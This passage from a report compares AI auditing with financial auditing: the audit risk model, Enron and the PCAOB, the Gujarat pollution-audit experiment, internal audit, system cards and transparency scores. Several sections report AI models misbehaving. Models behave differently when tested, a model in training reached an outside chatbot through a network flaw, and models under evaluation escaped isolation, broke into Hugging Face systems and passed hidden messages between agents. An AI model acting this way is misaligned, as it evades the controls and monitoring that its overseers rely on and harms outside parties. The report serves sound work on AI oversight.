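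More time would help even without deeper access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, about four times the week that evaluators had with the two Claude models. Charnock and colleagues think that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so evaluators who start 20 business days early may test a model quite different from the one the public gets.

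## What financial auditing shows about independence and confidentiality

People who buy shares in a listed company can't check its accounts themselves, so they depend on an auditor who has seen the contracts, payrolls and bank statements behind the figures. Brundage and colleagues see this as the key parallel with AI, because a financial auditor examines highly sensitive information in private and then tells the public whether the company's claims are credible. The company also pays the auditor, and the history of financial auditing provides a good deal of evidence about how that affects auditors' conclusions.

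### The three tiers in finance

Large companies employ internal auditors to check, for example, that nobody can both approve a payment and send it. These first-party auditors usually report to a committee of the board, which gives them some protection from the managers they examine. Investors don't normally see the auditors' findings. Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance on their own.

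Audits by customers are the original second-party audits. A bank that keeps its data with a cloud provider wants to know that the data are safe, but a provider with thousands of customers can't let each of them inspect its offices, so it hires an accounting firm to examine its controls once and gives the customers the report. In the US this is usually a SOC 2 report, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

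A SOC 2 report describes the controls and the auditor's tests in detail, which could help an attacker. The accounting firm therefore restricts it to readers such as customers and business partners, and providers normally ask them to sign an NDA first. These readers learn more than they would from a public report, but they can't warn anyone else about what they find. A provider that wants a report it can publish can commission a SOC 3 report, which leaves out the tests and their results. Under this report's definitions, a SOC 2 examination is a second-party audit.

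Brundage and colleagues note that some leading AI developers already commission SOC 2 reports. Such a report might confirm that a company cancels departing employees' passwords, but it isn't designed to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Outside scrutiny of AI-specific security, such as the protection of model weights, is much less developed.

A statutory audit is one that the law requires, such as the annual audit of a listed company's accounts. It is a third-party audit under this report's definitions, even though the company pays for it and the auditor has to keep the company's secrets, such as an unannounced merger.

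Investors still rely on statutory auditors, for reasons that have little to do with who pays them. In the US, auditors must by law tell the board about illegal acts they find, and the regulator must be told about serious ones that the board fails to deal with. Companies prepare their accounts under common accounting rules, and auditors test them under common auditing standards, so a second auditor with the same files should reach a similar conclusion. Investors who lose money can sue an auditor who was negligent or dishonest. A separate body inspects the auditors' work.

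The auditor's opinion is also public and takes one of four standard forms. A clean opinion means that the accounts are fair in all material respects, a qualified opinion means that they are fair apart from a stated exception, and an adverse opinion means that they are not fair. An auditor that couldn't get enough evidence issues a disclaimer. Readers can see which result the company received without seeing the auditor's files. AI audits rarely offer anything comparable. According to Lam and colleagues, most algorithm audits publish neither their outcomes nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. Financial auditors keep their files confidential even though their opinions are public, so a developer's need to protect its weights and data does not justify keeping an AI audit's verdict secret.

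### The audit risk model

Auditors can't check every transaction, so they need a way to decide how much testing is enough. The standard method is the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. The auditor can change only detection risk, so it estimates inherent and control risk and works out how low detection risk has to be.

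Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%, and assumes that a misstatement is certain to arise (inherent risk 100%) and that the company's controls have a 50% chance of catching it (control risk 50%). Detection risk can then be at most 5% ÷ (100% × 50%) = 10%. If the auditor can't rely on the controls at all, control risk is 100% and detection risk can be at most 5%.

Good controls reduce the number of invoices an auditor has to check. Suppose a material misstatement would mean errors in at least 5% of invoices, and finding one bad invoice is enough to alert the auditor. A random sample of n invoices then misses every error with probability at most 0.95ⁿ. The auditor needs 59 invoices to bring this below 5%, but only 45, about a quarter fewer, if good controls make a risk of just under 10% acceptable.

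The 5% is not the chance that a clean opinion is wrong. If misstatements really were certain and controls useless, every set of accounts would be wrong, and so would every clean opinion, however many errors the auditors caught. Setting inherent risk at 100% is a cautious planning assumption. In practice, auditors often rate the risks as high, medium or low instead of calculating with numbers.

To use the model for AI, an auditor would first need a definition of a material failure. This could be one successful request for help with a bioweapon, or some rate of smaller harms. Inherent risk would be the chance that the model is capable of the failure and prone to it. The auditor could again assume 100%. Control risk would be the chance that the developer's safeguards let the failure through. Somebody would have to measure this against attackers who adapt to the safeguards. Detection risk would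 have to be the chance that the auditor misses a failure that gets past the safeguards. If an unusual phrasing gets past both the developer's filter and the auditor's tests, the auditor will miss more of those failures than one would expect from its general success rate.

In the AuditBench experiments, an AI agent with the best available tool found the planted behaviour in 58.0% of runs, which implies a detection risk of 42.0%. If inherent risk were 100% and control risk 50%, audit risk would be 21%. Reducing it to 5% would require safeguards that stop about 88% of failures. The planted behaviours may not resemble real ones, so this calculation only illustrates how far AI auditing is from the figures accountants use. Accountants can also lower detection risk by drawing a bigger sample, but this doesn't work on a model that behaves differently when tested.

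### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms

The audit risk model does not include the risk that an auditor finds a problem and keeps quiet about it. Enron, a Texas energy company, hid debts in partnerships it kept off its books and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Brundage and colleagues cite figures showing that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. They identify two ways this compromised the audit: Andersen had to judge arrangements it had helped design, and its internal incentives rewarded staff for keeping the client happy.

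Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. Such a limit might not have helped with Enron, whose $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. But the money mattered a great deal to the partners and the office that handled the account. An AI audit firm could likewise stay under such a limit while the team that works on one developer depends on it completely.

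One scandal can't show that fees distort audits in general, since Andersen might have done poor work for other reasons. Credit ratings offer a better comparison. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Strobl and Xia on companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

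Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Companies also continued to pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

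### The inspector of auditors

Listed companies and brokerages fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, as CFO Dive reports, so an audit firm can't punish it for a bad inspection by withholding money. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and must approve its standards and budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and the law requires it to publish a report on each inspection. Inspectors choose most of the audits they examine by risk and some at random. The main result is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

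Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the figures for the six largest firms:

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

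The combined rate for the Big Four was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and more than doubled by 2022. Auditors of brokerages did far worse than the Big Four in 2025. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

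The PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on KPMG that a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The auditor may have reached the right answer without doing enough work to justify it. Because inspectors look for risky audits, their deficiency rates don't represent audits in general. Still, inspectors found that the biggest firms lacked the evidence for about a quarter of the opinions examined in 2023, two decades after the reforms.

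The fall to 8% could mean that audits improved, that inspections became gentler, or both. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, argued in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the firms were making meaningful progress. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a commentary published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that the trend since 2022 would have produced a rate of about 17%. It puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000, but that figure doesn't show whether the cause was better auditing, weaker inspection or a different choice of audits.

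The commentary also notes that all four reports had the same date in 2025 but were spread over nine weeks in 2026. Audit firms have 30 days to challenge a draft, so the board may have removed some findings after complaints, though CLS Blue Sky Blog concedes that this is speculation. The law keeps drafts and objections secret, so even if there were an innocent explanation, the PCAOB might not be allowed to give it.

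The PCAOB has become weaker in other ways. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, though the Senate removed the provision. The chair, Erica Williams, was forced out that July, and penalties for the year fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The SEC has replaced all but one of the board members, cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million, and reduced the chair's pay by 52%.

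In June 2026, the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that the largest audit firms must have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has since approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still awaits the SEC's clearance (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

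Lam and colleagues call this problem the "regress of mistrust", a phrase from the accounting scholar Michael Power. People who doubt a company turn to its auditor, and people who doubt the auditor turn to an inspector, whom they must also trust. The PCAOB's compulsory fee protects it from pressure by the audit firms it inspects, but not by the government, which appoints its board.

### The Gujarat experiment

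The best evidence that different incentives produce more honest audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average. Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper measurements at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000 rupees, which suggests that auditors often didn't take proper measurements.

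Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
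- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the original visit. The auditors knew that this might happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates (small particles in boiler smoke), but the colleges found that only 41% were. The auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Many auditors had apparently invented figures that would pass without looking too good.

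Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the drop at the dirtiest ones. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, where their pay did not depend on the plant's goodwill.

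Some false reporting persisted under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings. The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, higher pay alone leaves room for bribes, and repeat readings achieve little if lenient auditors still attract the most customers. They also have some non-randomised evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

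Making companies change auditors doesn't help much if they can choose a lenient replacement. Gujarat limited auditors to three years with the same plant, and its audits were still unreliable.

Success was easier in Gujarat than it would be with AI, for two reasons. A college could repeat a measurement with the same instrument in the same chimney and expect a similar reading, whereas two experts can examine the same AI model with different methods and both do competent work. Gujarat's regulator also acted on bad results. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their utilities disconnected at least once. Without a comparable threat, an honest audit might not change an AI developer's behaviour.

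### Other ways to pay AI auditors

Philanthropy and payments from developers now fund the organisations that assess AI models. Brundage and colleagues think that payment must never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor can still hope for more work from the same developer. As alternatives, they list payment by insurers, payment by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, a central fund run by a regulator, and an industry levy distributed by an independent body. They don't recommend any one of these, since there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

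An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want accurate audits. But it only cares about losses it has to cover. Insurers have asked governments to let them exclude some AI risks from their policies, and no insurer could pay for a worldwide catastrophe. A levy is closest to the central pool in Gujarat and to the fee that funds the PCAOB, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small one could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. Somebody would still have to choose the auditors, and if the developers ran the levy themselves, they could favour lenient ones.

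Who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. Unpaid reviewers would still depend on the developer to invite them back, even if a levy funded audits. The plants in Gujarat couldn't dismiss their auditors, and an equivalent rule for AI would give auditors a right to keep their access after an unfavourable report.

Random assignment would be difficult with so few developers and auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for specialised organisations that evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies. A random draw could assign a team that specialises in biological weapons to review cybersecurity. A public body could instead choose from a list of teams with the right skills, which would still take the decision away from the developer.

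Brundage and colleagues also propose a PCAOB for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could pay more than a government agency, and its standards would need government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation or impose fines after serious violations. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, much as the colleges did in Gujarat. To prevent capture, Brundage and colleagues want people from outside both the AI and audit industries on the board, several sources of funding, and several governments with the power to appoint and remove board members.

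The last of these safeguards looks important because one government was recently able to replace almost the whole board of the PCAOB. It is also the hardest to achieve, because a country with leading AI companies would have to let other governments help choose the people who decide who may inspect those companies.

### Where the analogy is weakest

Accountants have detailed rules for when a sale counts as revenue, but there are no equivalent rules for when a model is safe enough to release. Brundage and colleagues concede that no accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria exist for frontier AI. Courts can also judge a financial auditor against professional standards. Lam and colleagues point out that without such standards, AI auditors may face liability for false assurance with little guidance on how to avoid it.

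One reply is that auditors can start by comparing a developer's conduct with its own safety policy, the law and informal good practice. The system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) would serve as the equivalent of the financial statements. Investors in American railways used auditors in the nineteenth century, long before the US had common accounting rules, so standards can develop after the practice begins. This is a good argument for starting now, but early audits can establish only a limited amount, because a developer that promises very little can easily pass. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and want auditors to apply outside standards too, but those standards would still have to be agreed. AEF-1, a first set of standards for frontier AI evaluations, covers matters such as the evaluator's independence and access rather than how safe a model must be.

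Financial records also have a structure that helps auditors catch lies. Bookkeepers enter each transaction in at least two accounts, and the totals have to agree. Many entries also appear in someone else's records, so if a company claims to have a million dollars in the bank, the auditor can ask the bank. When a developer says its model failed a test of bioweapons knowledge, the auditor has no such outside record to check, and leaving out a test result doesn't make any totals disagree.

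Records of computing power are the nearest equivalent, and other companies can confirm some of them, such as cloud bills. These records could reveal a hidden training run, but not whether a known model is dangerous. For other claims, Brundage and colleagues suggest taking random samples of logs, comparing public documents with internal ones, and protecting or even paying whistleblowers. They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors already do a version of this when they issue a disclaimer or a qualified opinion, and AI auditors could do the same without waiting for better technology.

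Ledgers also give financial auditors less of an advantage than it seems. In 2020, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had listed as cash in the bank probably didn't exist. EY had approved its accounts for years. Outside records are useful only if the auditor checks them at the source. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They conclude that AI auditors should either state openly that their audits don't cover some kinds of deception or invest in unusually deep access and testing.

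The third difficulty is that AI systems change quickly. A company's annual accounts describe a period that is over, but an opinion on how a model behaves is meant to guide people who will use it next month, when the developer may have retrained it or changed its filters. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring to detect changes in the model's behaviour. Each certificate would list the conditions it depended on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if those conditions changed materially.

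This works best for claims about what the company did. If an auditor confirms that a developer ran the tests its policy required before a release, later updates can't make that false. Claims about the model's behaviour are harder, because nobody has agreed on how large a change should cancel a certificate. A financial auditor can start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, but there is no common unit for measuring how much more persuasive a model has become or how much weaker a filter is. Automated monitoring also requires permanent access to the developer's systems, which a developer with no legal obligation to provide it could withdraw after a bad result.

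## Self-audits by AI developers

A developer can start auditing a model during training, before any customer has used it, and can change the model if its employees find a problem. But the company also decides how thoroughly its employees look and what to tell the public about the results.

### The five stages of SMACTR

In the late 2010s, outside researchers found that commercial facial analysis systems already in use made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that companies look for such problems themselves before launch. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. In their procedure, called SMACTR after its five stages, a dedicated team of employees checks a product against the company's own declared principles, because the industry had no agreed standards.

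| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built which part, and interview them | Map of the people involved; report on the interviews; first list of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development team's records and note what is missing | Checklist; model cards; datasheets |
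| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rank the risks | Test results; chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs | Plan for fixing problems; design history file; summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool for screening possible cases of child abuse. During scoping, the auditors consider what harm a mistake would do and hardly examine the systems themselves. A mistake by the photo booth would annoy a customer, while one by the screening tool could lead to a child's death.

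In the mapping stage, the auditors begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. Even the photo booth has a fairness problem, because it may not work for autistic people whose expressions differ from those it was trained on, or for people from cultures with different conventions about smiling in photographs.

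The development team then gives the auditors its records. A model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and a datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. The datasheet for the booth's training photographs would show that about 78% of the people in them were 45 or younger. If a record doesn't exist, the auditors may be able to make the team write it, which few outside reviewers can do.

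The auditors test the smile detector with pictures designed to confuse it, and the child abuse screening tool with a range of family profiles to see whether it has learned biased associations with race or income. They then agree on fixes with the engineers. The booth can go ahead once the team has added more varied photographs and switched the smile trigger off by default. The child abuse project may have to stop. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea borrowed from medical device makers, so that others can later reconstruct how the company reached its decision.

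Because both products are invented, the paper provides no evidence on how many problems such audits catch. It also lets the company decide which systems to audit and how good a result has to be, such as how close the error rates for two groups must be before the auditors call the system fair.

### Auditors who report to the board

SMACTR's auditors present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team, who may be the people most eager to launch. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for auditors who answer to the board of directors. Schuett uses "internal audit" in the narrower corporate governance sense of a permanent team that checks whether a company's risk management works and doesn't necessarily test any models.

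Schuett starts from the Three Lines Model, which is popular in the financial industry. The people who build and sell the product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Specialists in the second line advise and monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors form the third line and stay out of the company's core operations.

The board needs internal auditors because most of its members work part-time and depend on executives for information. If the chief risk officer reports that a new model's risks are low, the head of internal audit tells the board how reliable that assessment is. Schuett gives the example of telling the board that "their method for evaluating risks is flawed".

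If a developer's safety policy requires it to stop work on a model whose safeguards are too weak for its abilities, the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate, because stopping would be extremely expensive. Internal auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to find out whether the company applied the policy in substance or only complied on paper. They could also examine how the company chose its tests, since a developer can avoid discovering a dangerous ability by never testing for it. Whistleblowers could also report concerns to them. Schuett imagines an engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

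Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These are correlations, which may arise because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also lists limitations: internal audit slows work down, senior managers can capture it, and it depends on individuals who can recognise bad practice. The last limitation may be the hardest to overcome in AI, because the people who understand the tests best are often the ones who designed them.

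When Schuett wrote, no public information indicated that the leading developers had an internal audit function, although they might have had one under another name. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional group of company leaders. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In Schuett's terms, the group looks like part of the second line, because its members are company leaders and it advises management.

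A developer that wants a third line has to decide what the auditors cover, how much technical information they see, whether they are employees or contractors, and how often they audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses these choices and their trade-offs. For example, contractors may be more independent than employees, but hiring them gives more people access to the company's secrets. Frequent audits stay relevant as models change, but they take up more of the staff's time.

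### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Developers publish much of their safety work in system cards. A system card counts as a self-audit only if it compares test results with limits the developer set in advance.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice, sets out some of these limits. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. For three of the four, it describes tiers of increasing danger. A model reaches the second tier for weapons if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production process without human intervention.

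Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests on which reaching a preset score suggests that the model may have reached a new tier. It then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". If the company can't rule out that a model has reached a tier, it sometimes treats the model as having done so. It also documents why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could invalidate that justification, a record that would be very useful to an outside auditor.

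The holistic judgement is the weak point because another team could weigh the same evidence differently. There is also no real limit on harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand.

A self-audit can still reach an inconvenient conclusion. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had put at this level, and the company's own rules then required stronger safeguards. The finding is more credible because it created work for OpenAI, although it also advertised the model's capabilities.

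A safety case is more ambitious than a system card. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk", of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. Developers can list test results in a system card and leave readers to work out what they imply, but in a safety case they have to make a claim, such as that a model in training can't reach the internet, and explain why the evidence supports it. Critics can then attack a particular step in the argument.

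OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But it describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

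In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles a model during research, internal use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet depend on the model to behave well.

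OpenAI tests how a model behaves before its staff use it, because the staff's version can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. It does this partly by replaying records of employees' past work with Codex, its coding tool. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes a system card, and outsiders also test the most capable models. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage.

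Anthropic asked a separate internal team, the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, to criticise its 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage work or oversight, and published the team's review with the report. The team agreed with the overall estimate of the risk but questioned some of the evidence and reasoning. Schuett mentions the team as a possible model for internal auditors who test whether an AI system can deceive them. The team's members are Anthropic employees, but readers can check their objections because the review is public.

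### What developers can do that outsiders can't

An incident at OpenAI shows the advantages of timing and control. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent was doing a search task in a training environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agent sent a question to an external chatbot through a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. By OpenAI's account, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, automated monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Stopping the job took about two and a half hours.

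OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection. The agent did this during training, so an outside team testing a finished model could not have seen it. An outsider who did see it would usually have had no power to stop the training. At about the same time, OpenAI abandoned the release of a new model over safety concerns (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

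Self-audits also expose fewer secrets. Employees can test the weights and search the training data on the company's own machines, so the company doesn't have to send a copy to anyone or negotiate an NDA. Employees could still steal or reveal what they see, but the audit doesn't give anyone outside the company access.

A good self-audit can make later outside audits easier because, as Raji and colleagues point out, it produces documents that third parties can use. An outsider who receives the design history file can check whether the company followed its own procedure without having to reconstruct years of decisions from interviews.

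### Pressure, blind spots and the choice of what to publish

The people who train a model often also test it. Schuett argues that they may downplay or ignore worrying results, perhaps without realising it, because they have strong incentives to release the model quickly. A separate internal team reduces this problem, but its members still work for a company that benefits from the release. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that audits can become a way to manage the company's reputation.

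Honest auditors can also miss a problem because they share the builders' assumptions. Raji and colleagues therefore want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to help review a product's ethics. For frontier models, the dangerous assumptions may be technical. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models got out through an internal service for fetching software packages. They also wrote files to that service to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

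According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI began its security response the day after the service became unstable and stopped. It later rebuilt its research systems and had teams of its strongest models look for ways out. These repairs were sensible, but they came after the escape. An outside specialist might have noticed the weakness earlier or might also have missed it, so the incident only supports having people with different assumptions examine a system, whoever employs them.

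Even a thorough self-audit does the public little good if the company keeps the results private. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites research which found that companies usually keep them private. OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for publication, but the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree about publishing it. Company leaders therefore have a large say in which failures become public.

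A published assessment can also be wrong. METR, for example, concluded that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much the company's AI progress was speeding up.

### What transparency scores measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main AI models. Companies earned one point for each of 100 items they disclosed adequately, of which 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

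The average score was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points from the year before, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

Twenty of the items concern training data. They include the largest sources of each kind of data, the pay and location of the people who produced some of it, the mix of languages and subjects, and whether any third party has direct access to the data. Wan and colleagues found training data to be one of the four topics on which companies disclosed least, along with computing power, how people use the models and the models' effects on the economy. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, although overlap can inflate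 scores.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't solve this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their main models but averaged 30 points, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81.

Companies scored better on safety testing. They usually published some evaluation of their models' risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat it, and only some allowed outsiders to test a model before release. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little benefit in a very good one.

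The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the items in 2025. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs published figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the exercise, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. This makes the index useful for getting companies to disclose information. In 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each.

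The scoring doesn't measure the quality of the work that companies disclose. Developers earn a point on one item if they evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out. A company could earn that point with a test that no model would fail, while a company with an excellent but secret testing programme would not. Another item covers whether the developer published the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its risk evaluations. Outsiders who repeat a test can discover a false result, but they won't learn about a more worrying test that the company ran and left out.

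## Reviews by outsiders under confidentiality agreements

In a second-party audit, an outsider works inside the company and can ask about a worrying test that never appeared in a system card. But the outsider also owes the developer confidentiality, so the public has to take part of the conclusion on trust.

### The pymetrics audit

Wilson, Mislove and their co-authors published an early audit of this kind in 2021. They examined Pymetrics, which had job applicants play computer games and used the results to predict who would suit a particular employer. American hiring guidelines include the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a selection method looks suspect if any group passes at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If half of the male applicants pass, for example, at least 40% of the women should. Pymetrics said it checked its models against this rule before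 employers used them.

Pymetrics paid for the audit and agreed on the questions with the researchers in advance. The researchers could read the company's code, so they could check its claim directly, and they used deliberately biased data to test whether the safeguard worked. They concluded that pymetrics did what it claimed. They didn't examine whether skill at the games predicts skill at a job, so an employer could still choose staff badly using a product that had passed the audit.

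The researchers published their methods, so critics could see how narrow the questions were. Later reviewers of frontier developers have seen far more, but readers have often had less information for judging their reviews.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. It therefore has no fee to lose by offending a developer. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it needs access to models and company data that only the developers can give. They also give it free tokens, the units of text they use to measure and charge for model use.

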